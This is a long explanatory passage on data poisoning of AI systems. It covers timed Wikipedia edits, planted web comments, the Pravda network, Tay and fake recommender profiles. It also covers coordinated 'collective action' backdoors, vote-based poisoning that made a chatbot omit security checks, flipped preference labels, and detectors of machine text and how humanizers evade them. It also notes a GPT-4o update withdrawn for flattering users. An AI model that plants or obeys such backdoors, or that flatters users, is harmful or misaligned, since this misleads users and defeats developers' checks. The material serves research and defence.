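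Six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, now come with hashes of the images, and the most popular download program can check them. A strict check is secure but wasteful, because it rejects any image that has changed at all. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. Many of the other 1.8 million had presumably changed because the site resized or re-encoded them.

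The second method targeted the snapshots that Wikipedia publishes twice a month, which developers use as training data and which followed a predictable schedule. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, often within minutes, but an edit made shortly before an article is copied stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer soon undoes it. Carlini and colleagues estimated from 18 months of edit records, without making any edits themselves, that well-timed edits could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia. Most of the other languages they studied were easier to poison, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%.

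Carlini and colleagues don't expect anybody to reach such figures, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans vandals. The weakness would matter more for a few chosen articles, where an attacker could try repeatedly. They proposed two defenses. Wikipedia's articles could be copied in random order over a whole day, which would protect about 90% of them from a randomly timed edit, or each snapshot could be held back until trusted moderators had corrected it. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the procedure.

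### Comments by the thousand

Readers' comments require neither money nor timing, only persistence. Graf and colleagues put the chance that an attempt on a random crawled page ends up in the training data at about 0.13%, so to get 250 poisoned documents included, a poisoner needs

250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000

attempts. Of these 190,000 pages, about 6,500 have a comment section. Text extraction keeps the comment on about 4,600 of them, and the filters let about 250 through. Most of the attempts therefore fail at once, and someone who first looks for pages with comments needs only about 6,300 of those.

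This is a small job for software that posts comments automatically. But the estimate understates the work, because it ignores moderators and includes sites where commenters need an account. In another count by Graf and colleagues, only 23% of the pages with comment software let strangers post without one. Restricting the attempts to such pages raises the number of random pages to about 820,000, if the other stages stay the same.

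The figure of 250 is the weakest part, because it comes from documents of about 1,700 tokens each, while a planted comment has around 50 tokens. If the total number of tokens matters, the poisoner would have to get about 8,400 comments into the dataset, which would take more than 6 million attempts on random pages.

Better-written planted comments don't seem much more likely to pass the filters. Graf and colleagues had a language model revise comments over several rounds, each time telling it which earlier versions had passed, and survival did not significantly improve. One likely reason is that the pipeline evaluates whole pages, and the comment is only a small part of the page. A comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed despite being obviously false.

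Advertisements, by contrast, do not get in. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 stored pages and found no text advertisements. Almost 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because an advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl doesn't run it. When they loaded 10,000 of the pages in a real browser, most slots filled, but usually inside a separate frame whose content does not become part of the page. The few that did add text to the page contained automatic suggestions from Google or stray bits of code, and no text written by an advertiser.

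### After a model rewrites the page

Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested whether planted text survives this step. They took pages that had already passed the filters and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite each one paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Random gibberish planted for a backdoor survived on 1.2% of the pages. On pages meant to teach a model to comply with harmful requests, the harmful content survived in 70.0% of cases, but the trigger survived in only 6.7%. Claims that one company is better than its rival survived on 65.3% of the pages.

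A rewriting model keeps a paragraph's meaning and drops meaningless strings, so it disrupts a backdoor that depends on an odd string much more than it disrupts a false claim. Rewriting may therefore protect well against these backdoors, which need the fewest poisoned documents, but about two thirds of the planted claims survive, and rewriting improves their English. A trigger that is part of ordinary language, such as a company's name, would presumably survive more often than a meaningless one, but the experiment did not test this.

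### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, is the example people cite most readily of real propaganda aimed at AI. ExecutiveGov summarises two investigations of it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described a coordinated attempt by the network to get AI models to reproduce Russian disinformation, and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab then found that popular chatbots cite websites associated with the network. ExecutiveGov puts both under the question of how AI data can be corrupted, just after the 250-document experiment, so a reader could easily conclude that the network has poisoned the models.

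The citations do not support that conclusion, because a chatbot that cites a page has normally just looked it up.

*Poisoning AI Training Data*, a post on Schneier on Security, quotes an article in which a journalist describes publishing a web page of lies about which technology reporters are best at eating hot dogs, with the journalist in first place. Leading chatbots repeated the lies less than 24 hours later. Training and releasing a new model takes far longer than a day, so the chatbots almost certainly found the page through search. This was probably not a case of poisoned training data, despite the post's title.

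A chatbot that still repeats a page after it has been deleted was not necessarily trained on it, because it may be drawing on a search index or a stored copy. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, set up 20 websites that gave each visiting crawler slightly different facts, such as a different home town for the same invented person. They asked 18 chatbots about the sites and could tell from the answers which crawler had supplied the information. Many chatbots relied on material collected by search engines, and some answered from stored copies. Taking a site offline had little effect on the answers once its content was in an index.

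There is still a case that models have learned from the network. Its pages are public, developers train on public pages, and the pipelines examined above do not check whether a claim is true, so some of the network's text has probably entered a training set. Graf and colleagues found that repeated claims shift what small models prefer.

A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that training on the text had much effect. The preferences in that experiment largely disappeared after post-training, and the network's claims about a well-covered war compete with many other reports. On an obscure subject, search may return the network's page because there are few others, which would explain wrong answers even if training on the text had no effect.

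Researchers could get better evidence by asking the models the same questions with web access switched off, and comparing versions whose training data ended before a claim first appeared with versions whose data ended after. Even a clear difference might not show that the models learned the claim from the network, because other outlets, and people quoting them, may have spread it too. Tracing the claim to the network would require an invented detail that appeared nowhere else, like the home towns that Seiden and colleagues made up for their crawlers.

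## Ratings, clicks and feedback given to mislead

Ratings, clicks and votes reach a model more directly than planted web pages do, because the company that trains the model collects them from its own users.

### What Tay learned and what it repeated

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a teenage girl, on Twitter on March 23, 2016. The company took it offline within 16 hours, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, some of which praised Hitler. Many of those tweets required no learning, though people often cite Tay as proof that users can poison a model. Walker (2016) explained in the magazine Reason that Tay would repeat any words a user told it to. A report on Zeus News, based on a search through the tweets, also found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had written.

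Other tweets from Tay were not copies. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. At the launch, Fortune (2016) reported that Microsoft had trained Tay on anonymised public data and that Tay would record its conversations to adapt how it spoke to each person. The answer may have come from what users taught Tay or from the original data. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, which fits either explanation. The NIST taxonomy lists Tay as a real case of poisoning. That may be right for part of Tay's output, but the copied tweets are not evidence of poisoning.

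### Fake profiles in a recommender

A recommender predicts what someone will like from the behaviour of people with similar taste, so an attacker can create fake users who appear to share that taste. In the table below, Ana has not seen film X. The site predicts her rating as a weighted average of other users' ratings of the film. Each user's weight is 1/(1 + d), where d is the sum of the differences between that user's ratings and Ana's for films 1 to 3.

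| User | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film X | d | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 1 | ? | | |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Cara | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 1/11 |
| Each of three fake profiles | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1/3 |

Using only Ben's and Cara's ratings, the site predicts that Ana would give film X about 2.2. Adding the three fake profiles raises the prediction to 4.2. If those profiles had given film X a 1 instead of a 5, the prediction would have fallen to 1.4.

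The attacker doesn't need to know Ana's ratings, because fake profiles that rate well-known films roughly as most people do resemble many users at once. If the fake profiles had rated the three films 1, 1 and 5, they would have resembled Ana less and raised the prediction only to 3.2. On a real site Ana would have many more genuine neighbours, so three fake profiles would barely change the prediction for a popular film, but they could still shift it for a film that hardly anyone has rated.

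Researchers call the use of fake profiles to manipulate a recommender system a shilling attack. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) point out that an attacker can design these profiles almost freely, since no real person has to use the recommendations those profiles receive, and that the attacks often do the company considerable harm.

### Random searches and clicks

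Some people give a company misleading data about themselves without trying to promote anything. TrackMeNot, a browser extension that Daniel Howe and Helen Nissenbaum released in 2006, sends random searches in the background to hide the user's own. AdNauseam, a later tool they made with Mushon Zer-Aviv, hides advertisements and clicks on them automatically.

Peddinti and Saxena tested TrackMeNot in *On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation* (2010). They gave ordinary classifiers a short history of each user's real searches. The classifiers picked out about half of the later real searches and mistook almost none of the artificial ones for real. AdNauseam did better in a test that its makers described in 2021. Google's advertising system accepted at least some of its clicks as genuine.

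Neither tool is likely to have much effect on a model trained on all users' data. Random clicks don't favour any particular product, so they largely cancel out, much as randomly flipped labels do.

### A share of the users agrees on a change

Users have far more influence if they all make the same change. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) studied groups that agree on how to alter their own data before a company trains on it. Freelancers on a job platform, for example, might all add an unusual symbol to their résumés so that the platform's classifier learns to give any résumé with that symbol a desirable label. This is technically a backdoor with the symbol as its trigger, but Hardt and colleagues call their approach "decidedly not adversarial" because the freelancers are pursuing legitimate interests that differ from the company's.

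*Performative Prediction* (2023) gives the main result in its simplest form:

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × ξ

- α is the share of users who take part.
- ξ is the share of ordinary data that already carries the signal.
- S(α) is the probability that the classifier gives the chosen label to a random input once someone has added the signal to it.

The formula assumes that participants can change both their data and its label, and that the company trains the best possible classifier for the data it receives.

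Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 users take part, so α is 0.01, and 0.1% of ordinary résumés already carry the signal. Then S is at least 1 − 99 × 0.001, or 90.1%. This bound comes from counting examples. The classifier gives an input the chosen label unless ordinary examples of the same input are at least as common as the group's. Since 99 ordinary résumés carry the signal, they can prevent that label on at most 99 of the group's 1,000 examples, or 9.9%.

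If 1% of ordinary résumés carried the signal, the guarantee would fall to 1%. If none did, the formula would guarantee success to a group of any size. That isn't realistic, because the proof assumes that the company knows the exact distribution of the data, and a real model may learn nothing from a single odd résumé.

Users often can't change the labels, so they can add the signal only to data that already have the desired label. The bound then becomes 1 − ((1 − p)/(pα)) × ξ, where p is the lowest probability of that label for any input. With p = 0.1, the guarantee in the example drops from 90.1% to 10%.

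Hardt and colleagues tested the theory by training a small language model more than 2,000 times to recognise IT skills in résumés. When they changed both text and labels, altering fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés was enough to control the model's answers consistently. When they changed only the text, they had to alter about 10% of the résumés with the target label, or 1% to 5% of the whole dataset. The target label then reliably appeared among the predicted skills, but not always at the top.

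A group also has to persuade people to join. Hardt and colleagues suppose that joining has a cost c for each member, and that outsiders still get a share γ of the benefit. Joining is then worthwhile only if the group's success rate, S(α), is greater than c/(1 − γ). If the cost is 0.2 and outsiders get 70% of the benefit, a selfish user will wait until the group already succeeds more than two thirds of the time.

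### One song in many playlists

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner applied the idea to music. They took a public version of the model that the streaming service Deezer uses to continue playlists, and trained it on 980,000 playlists from Spotify users. They added one song by an imaginary group's favourite artist to some of these playlists, a change the owners would hardly notice.

They measured amplification, the share of new playlists for which the model recommends the song divided by the share of training playlists that contain it. When the group changed 0.02% of the playlists, about 200, amplification was zero if it inserted the song at random positions and averaged 22.8 if it coordinated the positions. The coordinated insertions put the song next to songs that few other playlists contained, so a single insertion could outweigh all the other training data for that context, which is also why a rare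 trigger works.

Even with an amplification of 22.8, the model recommended the song for only about 0.5% of new playlists. That could still be valuable for an unknown musician. Other listeners lost little. Even when the group controlled more than 3% of the playlists, fewer than 15% of the song's recommendations displaced a song the listener would have wanted. But Baumann and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that a famous artist, or one person with many playlists, could use the same method.

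### Groups that pull in different directions

These results assume that there is only one group and that all its members follow instructions. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, 2025) repeated the résumé experiment with two groups. Groups that succeeded nearly 100% of the time on their own could fall to about 25% when both acted at once. Groups conflicted when they used the same signal for different labels. But two groups with different symbols also interfered with each other, because the software that splits text into tokens treated both symbols as the same one.

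They also simulated groups of 10 to 50 people who changed their film ratings to the highest or lowest score. Two groups that promoted different films helped each other, and so did two that tried to demote different films. A group promoting some films and a group demoting others hindered each other, even though the experimenters had picked members with very different tastes and each group had its own target films.

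Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, extended the success bound to such cases. In its most cautious form, for a perfect classifier, it is:

S(α₁) ≥ 1 − (α₂/α₁) × o − ((1 − α₁ − α₂)/α₁) × ξ

α₁ and α₂ are the two groups' shares of the users, and o is the share of the second group's data that carries the first group's signal. If each group has 1% of the users and ξ is 0.1%, the first group's guarantee is 90.2% with no overlap and 70.2% with 20% overlap, and there is no guarantee with complete overlap.

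The second group may be members who got the instructions wrong. In experiments in *Sync or Sink*, errors in both the symbol and the label cut the success of a group with 0.5% of the users from nearly 100% to under 60%. A group half that size did better with 10% of its members making mistakes than the larger group did with 40%. An organiser may therefore gain more from giving clear instructions than from recruiting more members.

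Later papers describe ways for groups to estimate in advance whether they will succeed. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) shows how members can do this with their pooled data, and concludes that larger platforms may be more vulnerable. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) gives bounds that a group can calculate while knowing only part of what the other groups are doing. The bounds held for classifiers trained on altered US census data.

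### How a thumbs-up becomes a training signal

Chatbot developers have collected ratings from the public for years. Meta's BlenderBot 3 opened to American adults in August 2022 and let them rate each message with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and give a reason for disliking it (*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, 2023). In a survey of 526 ChatGPT users for *Constraining Participation* (2024), 76% had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons.

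Instead of training a second model to predict people's judgements, a developer can train the chatbot on the votes directly. One such method, KTO, uses this loss for each rated answer:

loss = 1 − σ(f × β × (r − z))

The vote f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The term r is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability in the original model, and z measures how far the model has drifted from the original overall. The constant β sets the strength of the effect, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Training lowers the loss by making liked answers more probable and disliked ones less probable, regardless of whether they are true.

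### One user's votes

A user can poison a chatbot's training data by voting on its answers, without writing any of them. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who used prompts that made the model give either a true or a false statement, each about half the time. The attacker then voted for the false statement and against the true one. A prompt that always produced the false statement would have worked less well, because training can do little to raise a probability that is already close to 100%.

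Researchers trained Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of which came from the attacker. In one test, the false claim was that an invented animal exists. The model chose this claim in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and 65% afterwards. For false financial news, the figure rose from 34% to 80.7%. Even 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 ordinary ones produced a figure of 73%, so here too the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed.

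But people rarely ask a chatbot multiple-choice questions, and the false claims rarely appeared in answers to open questions. Even when half of 10,000 votes were poisoned, only 16% of open answers contained the planted falsehood. By contrast, with only 200 poisoned votes, 60% of the programs the model wrote skipped a security check. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it's easier to make a model favor something it can already do than to overwrite facts it has learned.

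They also say that the attack works comparably well with DPO, a method that trains on pairs of answers. Their own figures, 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open ones, hardly support this, so the training method may matter a good deal. The experiment also didn't involve an attack on a live chatbot. The ordinary votes came from a public dataset, and commercial developers may have safeguards that the experiment could not include.

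### Poisoned preferences

A dishonest paid annotator can flip a preference by choosing the worse of two answers. *SAFER* (2025) cites experiments in which flipping 0.3% of the preferences was enough to manipulate a model, and others in which adding 0.5% poisoned preferences planted a backdoor. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes another attack, in which flipped preferences taught a model to write unusually long answers whenever a prompt began with a certain word.

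Flipping preference labels requires different access from adding new preferences. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that someone who flips labels is limited to comparisons already in the dataset and must work out which to change. According to *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), a small, well-chosen set of flips can steer a model towards a chosen behaviour, while an attacker who adds preferences may need many. Choosing well presumably requires a view of the whole dataset, which an intruder or employee might have but a customer does not. Customers can only add votes, unless they donate whole conversations to crowdsourced fine-tuning, a setting that *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) examines.

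### Why opinions are so hard to audit

An auditor has no correct answer to check a rating against, and a sincere person might give almost any rating. Preference datasets also contain many honest mistakes and disagreements, so an odd entry is not suspicious in itself. Disagreement even helps a poisoner. When Hardt and colleagues replaced some of the labels in their résumé data with random ones, groups that could change only the text became much more successful, because the ordinary data no longer counteracted their changes as consistently.

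Coordination is a better sign of manipulation than content, but honest people coordinate too. Suppose 500 customers mark down a chatbot's answers about a strike in one afternoon. They could be union members who found the answers unfair or people paid by the employer's publicity agency, and the votes would look the same. Readers on TikTok have organised to rate and discuss books by marginalised authors, hoping to make a recommender show those books more often. A filter that removes coordinated ratings would remove theirs as well. The company may not want to remove them, since *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) finds that such a campaign can benefit a platform that earns money from engagement.

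Karan, Karahalios and colleagues object to calling all such groups attackers, because this assumes that the system they act on is good for everyone and worth defending. The objection is reasonable, but it leaves auditors without a rule for telling which campaigns are legitimate. Someone has to decide that, because it can't be determined from the data.

Sincere votes can also teach a model bad behaviour. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) shows a real conversation in which a user tricked a chatbot into a harmful answer and then praised it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users too much, and later said that a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes had probably contributed. As far as anyone knows, those users just liked the answers and had no plan to change the model.

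A company knows more about a vote than about a web page its crawler collects, including which account cast the vote and when. It can use these records to catch one person running 500 accounts, but they are much less useful against 500 real people who have agreed to vote dishonestly.

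## How human-made and machine-made data become hard to tell apart

A company that collects feedback can see which account sent a comment, but not whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. Developers have the same difficulty with web pages, pictures and code. This matters for poisoning because an auditor could use style and origin, among other clues, to decide which data to trust.

### Text with two authors

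Some publishers post a model's output unchanged. Other people edit a draft written by a model, or have a model polish a draft they wrote themselves. Researchers don't agree on what to call the result. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) counts any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose, even if the model changed only 2% of the words. Pangram, a company that sells AI detectors, applies its label for AI-assisted text only above a certain amount of editing. A survey that uses the first definition will find more machine-made text than one that uses the second, even if the detector is perfect.

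Developers further mix human and machine writing when they have a model rephrase web pages for training. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which describes software for generating synthetic data, cites a playbook for producing trillions of tokens of it. Rephrasing leaves an expert's page and a spammer's page written in the same model's style, but most false claims planted in the original survive.

### The machine-made share of the web

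The most thorough estimate of AI-generated text on the web comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026). They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, the last from August 2026. In that snapshot, about 24% of pages with at least 500 characters of text contained some that a model had written or edited. The share was 33% for pages only in English and 17% for pages with no English. It was 29.5% on .com addresses but about 6% on .edu and .gov ones, and it was lowest on the sites that other important sites link to most. The overall share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since then.

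Nobody can check these pages one by one, so the estimate corrects for the errors of a detector. In its simplest form the correction is

share = (q − f) / (r − f)

where q is the share of pages the detector flags, f is the share of human pages it wrongly flags, and r is the share of machine-made pages it catches. Visokay and colleagues could measure f well, because almost any flag on a page stored before 2022 must be a mistake. Their main detector, a free version of Pangram's, wrongly flagged 4.5% of old English pages and 28.5% of old pages that mixed English with another language.

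The researchers had to estimate r, the share of machine-written text that the detector catches, from collections of texts with known authors, because no one has a labelled sample of today's web. For languages other than English, r was only 36% on text from 2023 models. If the detector catches twice as much on real pages, the 17% estimate falls by about half. The researchers also ran a second detector, Binoculars, on English pages, but according to their own fitted model it did little better than chance. The overall figure therefore depends mostly on one detector.

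Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* reports a much lower figure. The same free detector flagged 10% of 10,000 English pages from July 2026, also from Common Crawl. Pew did not correct for errors, but that alone doesn't obviously explain the threefold gap. Pew's detector flagged about 1% of .com pages from before ChatGPT, so Pew probably used a stricter threshold. By the formula, the true share would be 33% only if the detector caught about 28% of machine-made pages, which is possible if many of them are lightly edited. Both figures are hard to interpret without knowing how each study defined machine-made text and what threshold it used.

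The share is higher among new pages. Pew found signs of AI authorship on over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release. For *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, the marketing agency Graphite ran three commercial detectors on 55,400 English articles and averaged the results. By this count, the share of new articles written primarily by AI reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Even if that share stays level, the share of all pages can keep rising as new pages are added to the old ones. Graphite did not test how its detectors handle model drafts that a person has edited. It also counted only pages with the markup that identifies an article to search engines, which probably favours commercial sites. Newspapers seem to use models less. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit that found signs of AI in about 9% of 186,000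 articles published by American newspapers in summer 2025.

### Pictures and code

Measurements for images are patchier. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) labelled TikTok and Instagram search results in Spain, Germany and Poland. It found AI imagery in about 25% of results on TikTok and 4.9% on Instagram, and most of it looked like photography. The labellers couldn't always decide whether a picture was synthetic. Similarly, *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) asked 165 people to tell real photographs from generated ones, and they were right 54% of the time. Pavão chose difficult cases on purpose, so people may do better on an average picture.

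*Who is using AI to code?* (2025) estimates that AI generated over 30% of the Python functions that US programmers put on GitHub by the end of 2024. The estimate comes from a classifier trained on human functions written in 2018 and machine-made counterparts. For each counterpart, one model described a human function in English and another wrote code from the description. If programmers' habits have changed since 2018, the classifier may mislabel some newer human code as AI-generated.

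Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, looked instead for explicit traces, such as a note in a commit (a saved set of changes) that names the tool. In projects with at least one such commit, AI's share of commits rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. These figures are lower bounds, since many tools leave no trace. Even when a tool does leave traces, the count depends heavily on how one searches for them. They found 850,157 commits by Anthropic's Claude Code in one snapshot, but a search for its official account alone would have found 3.3% of them.

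### Crowdworkers who ask a chatbot

Researchers and developers also pay people to write answers, and a worker paid per task can save effort by pasting in answers from a chatbot. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey about drones on two platforms in the summer of 2025 and recorded what participants typed, copied and pasted. They suspected a participant of using a chatbot if that person copied survey text and pasted in an answer, pasted text for every open question, or admitted to using one. They suspected 8% of the 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of the 49 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

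The samples are small, and Xu and Malkin could not confirm their suspicions. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so a few people may have operated many accounts. The difference between the platforms is still too large to be due to chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk seemed to reduce the use of chatbots, but 29.4% of the responses were then of little use, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

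The suspected chatbot users also expressed different opinions. For example, they were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces such as bedrooms. Xu and Malkin can't tell whether a model chose those answers or a careless participant clicked at random. Either way, a model trained on the survey would learn preferences that perhaps nobody holds.

Some of this material does reach training sets. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had paid crowdworkers for written answers, 38 had done so to train models, and 44 had noticed machine-written answers. About one in seven of those 44 had kept such answers in their data without any special treatment. (Nine of the 155 admitted to using AI to fill in parts of this survey too.)

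The most common warning signs they named were an AI-like style and unusually fast completion. Speed may be an unreliable sign, because the suspected chatbot users in Xu and Malkin's study took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six, though the difference was not statistically significant.

### How detectors work

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is, and need no labelled examples. A language model tends to generate words to which it assigns a high probability, so another language model can usually predict its text better than a person's. But predictability also depends on the subject, so a machine-made recipe for nettle ice cream may contain more unexpected words than a human letter of complaint. Binoculars therefore uses two models. It measures how unlikely the text is under one of them, and divides this by how unlikely one model's predictions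 are under the other. The divisor is high when the subject is unusual.

Trained classifiers learn from texts with known authors, as a spam filter does. The classifier may be a large neural network, like Pangram's, or something much simpler. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, used a weighted sum of only 14 features, such as sentence length and the variety of words. It distinguished human texts from those of eight models with 92% accuracy. The two most consistently useful features were the variety of words and how evenly the text used them. Machine-made text scored higher on both.

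The third approach, a watermark, requires the generator's cooperation. Before the model chooses each token, a secret key marks part of the vocabulary as green, and the program makes green tokens somewhat more likely. Anyone with the key can count them later. In a common setting, which *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) uses, a quarter of the vocabulary is green. A human text of T tokens should then contain about T/4 green ones, and the count G gives the score

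z = (G − T/4) / √(T × 1/4 × 3/4)

In a 200-token text, a person would use about 50 green tokens, the ones the watermark favors, by chance. A text with 80 scores 4.9, meaning its count is 4.9 standard deviations above that average. If someone paraphrases the text until only 60 tokens are green, the score drops to 1.6, which many human texts reach. Watermark detection also can't identify text from a model whose developer never added a watermark.

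### Accuracy on edited and paraphrased text

Current detectors do very well on unaltered text. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), the detectors Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts or on a set of new texts from recent models. Because the sample included only 200 human texts, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 1.5%. *Frontier models need only one text* reports that general-purpose chatbots also almost never label human writing as machine-made.

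In Graphite's test, Pangram flagged 1.8% of articles dated before ChatGPT, which Graphite counted as false positives. Visokay and colleagues ran a commercial version of Pangram on 20,100 pages that Common Crawl had stored before 2022, and it flagged only two. One possible explanation is that Graphite took its articles from a 2026 crawl, and some site owners had by then rewritten old articles with a model and kept the original dates. If so, Pangram was right to flag some of the articles that Graphite counted as errors.

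Editing makes detection much harder for some methods. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) cites a test of Binoculars and a similar method, both set to wrongly flag 1% of human text. They caught 91–94% of text that a model wrote from scratch, but only 15–31% of human text that a model rewrote. Visokay and colleagues describe another test, on 258 texts that people wrote with current models. The models supplied a median of 77% of the tokens. Binoculars flagged 34% of these texts, while the free Pangram detector flagged 94%.

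Shan, Lee and Hao had models edit human texts and compared the results with generated text. Generated text was more varied than human text on both of their main features, but editing raised variation only slightly on one and lowered it on the other, so edited text is not simply a milder form of generated text. They scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random machine-made text a higher score than a random human one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their 14-feature classifier reached 0.97 for generated text but only 0.80 for edited text. EditLens, a neural classifier trained to recognise editing, reached 0.97 for edited text, though it probably benefited because the editing instructions came from the EditLens paper. A newer system, *MixDetect* (2026), scores each word separately to show where the editing took place.

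Writers who want to hide machine-made text from detectors can rewrite it with commercial "humanizers". *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) compared detector scores for 1,344 recent texts before and after such rewriting. The correlation between Pangram's and GPTZero's scores fell from 0.74 to 0.19, so an auditor could not rely on agreement between the two. Detectors may also do well in laboratory tests for trivial reasons. *Humanized but Still True?* cites a finding that line breaks alone were enough to separate human from machine text in parts of several test collections.

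### A limit on every detector

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) proves that the performance of any detector is limited by how much human and machine text differ. It measures this difference by the total variation distance (TV), which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two sources assign to the same set of texts. TV is 0 if people and models write identically and 1 if their texts never overlap.

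A detector, in effect, selects a set of texts to flag. If that set contains a share x of human texts, it can contain at most x + TV of machine-made ones, and never more than all of them. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the share of machine-made texts caught against x, so it can't exceed the area under this upper limit:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

At TV = 0.2 this is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of human texts could then catch at most 25% of the machine-made ones.

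Current machine-written text does not seem to be very close to the point where detection becomes impossible. The share of machine text a detector catches, minus the share of human text it wrongly flags, can never exceed the total variation distance (TV) between the two. In Shan, Lee and Hao's test, EditLens caught 91% of edited texts and wrongly flagged 5% of human ones, which implies a TV of at least about 0.86 for those texts. The theorem matters more for future text, because TV falls as models get better at imitating people. Watermarking partly avoids this problem by deliberately making machine text different from human text.

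*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) replies that the limit applies to one text at a time. Suppose that 60% of machine-made texts and 40% of human texts have some feature, such as a summary at the end, and don't otherwise differ. TV is then 0.2, and a guess based on one text is wrong 40% of the time. But if an auditor has 100 independent texts from the same source, the expected number with the feature is 60 for a model and 40 for a person, and a cut-off at 50 gives the wrong answer less than 3% of the time. The chance of a mistake falls exponentially with the number of texts.

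This could work for a website with thousands of pages or an account with a long history, but not for a single comment or a forum where many people write. The texts must also be independent, and on the web they often aren't. Visokay and colleagues found that false alarms cluster on particular sites, probably because the detector reacts to a site's page template. Checking 100 pages with the same template may therefore repeat the same mistake 100 times.

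### What is left after filtering

Suppose a developer wants only human text and starts with a million documents, half of them machine-made. A detector catches 90% of the machine-made ones and wrongly flags 5% of the human ones. The developer deletes everything flagged, which leaves 50,000 machine-made and 475,000 human documents. The machine-made share is now

50,000 / (50,000 + 475,000) ≈ 9.5%

The filter removes most of the machine-made documents, but nearly one in ten of those that remain is still machine-made, and nobody knows which. Filtering works much less well on text that a model has rewritten. A detector that catches 31% of the machine-made documents and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones leaves 345,000 machine-made documents and 495,000 human ones, so 41% of what remains is machine-made.

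The 25,000 human documents lost in the first case aren't a random sample either. The free Pangram detector has a 28.5% error rate on pages that mix English with another language, so a filter based on it would delete more than a quarter of such pages written by people.

### Model collapse

Apart from concerns about poisoning, developers have reason to want human text because it helps them avoid model collapse, the loss of rare cases, and eventually of quality, when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models. Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes 1,000 texts to train its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. If that happens, the successor never learns about the disease, and neither does any model trained only on the successor's output.

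*Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) credits Shumailov and colleagues with demonstrating the effect in 2024. Models trained again and again on synthetic data gradually forgot the original distribution and ended up producing uniform and often meaningless output. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that this has to happen for bell-shaped data if each generation's output replaces the original. After T generations, the expected TV between the model's output and the original data is at least

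1 − exp(−T²d / (128πn))

where d is the effective number of dimensions in the data and n is the smallest sample size. With d = 100 and n = 10,000, this guarantees a distance of only 0.2% after 10 generations but 22% after 100.

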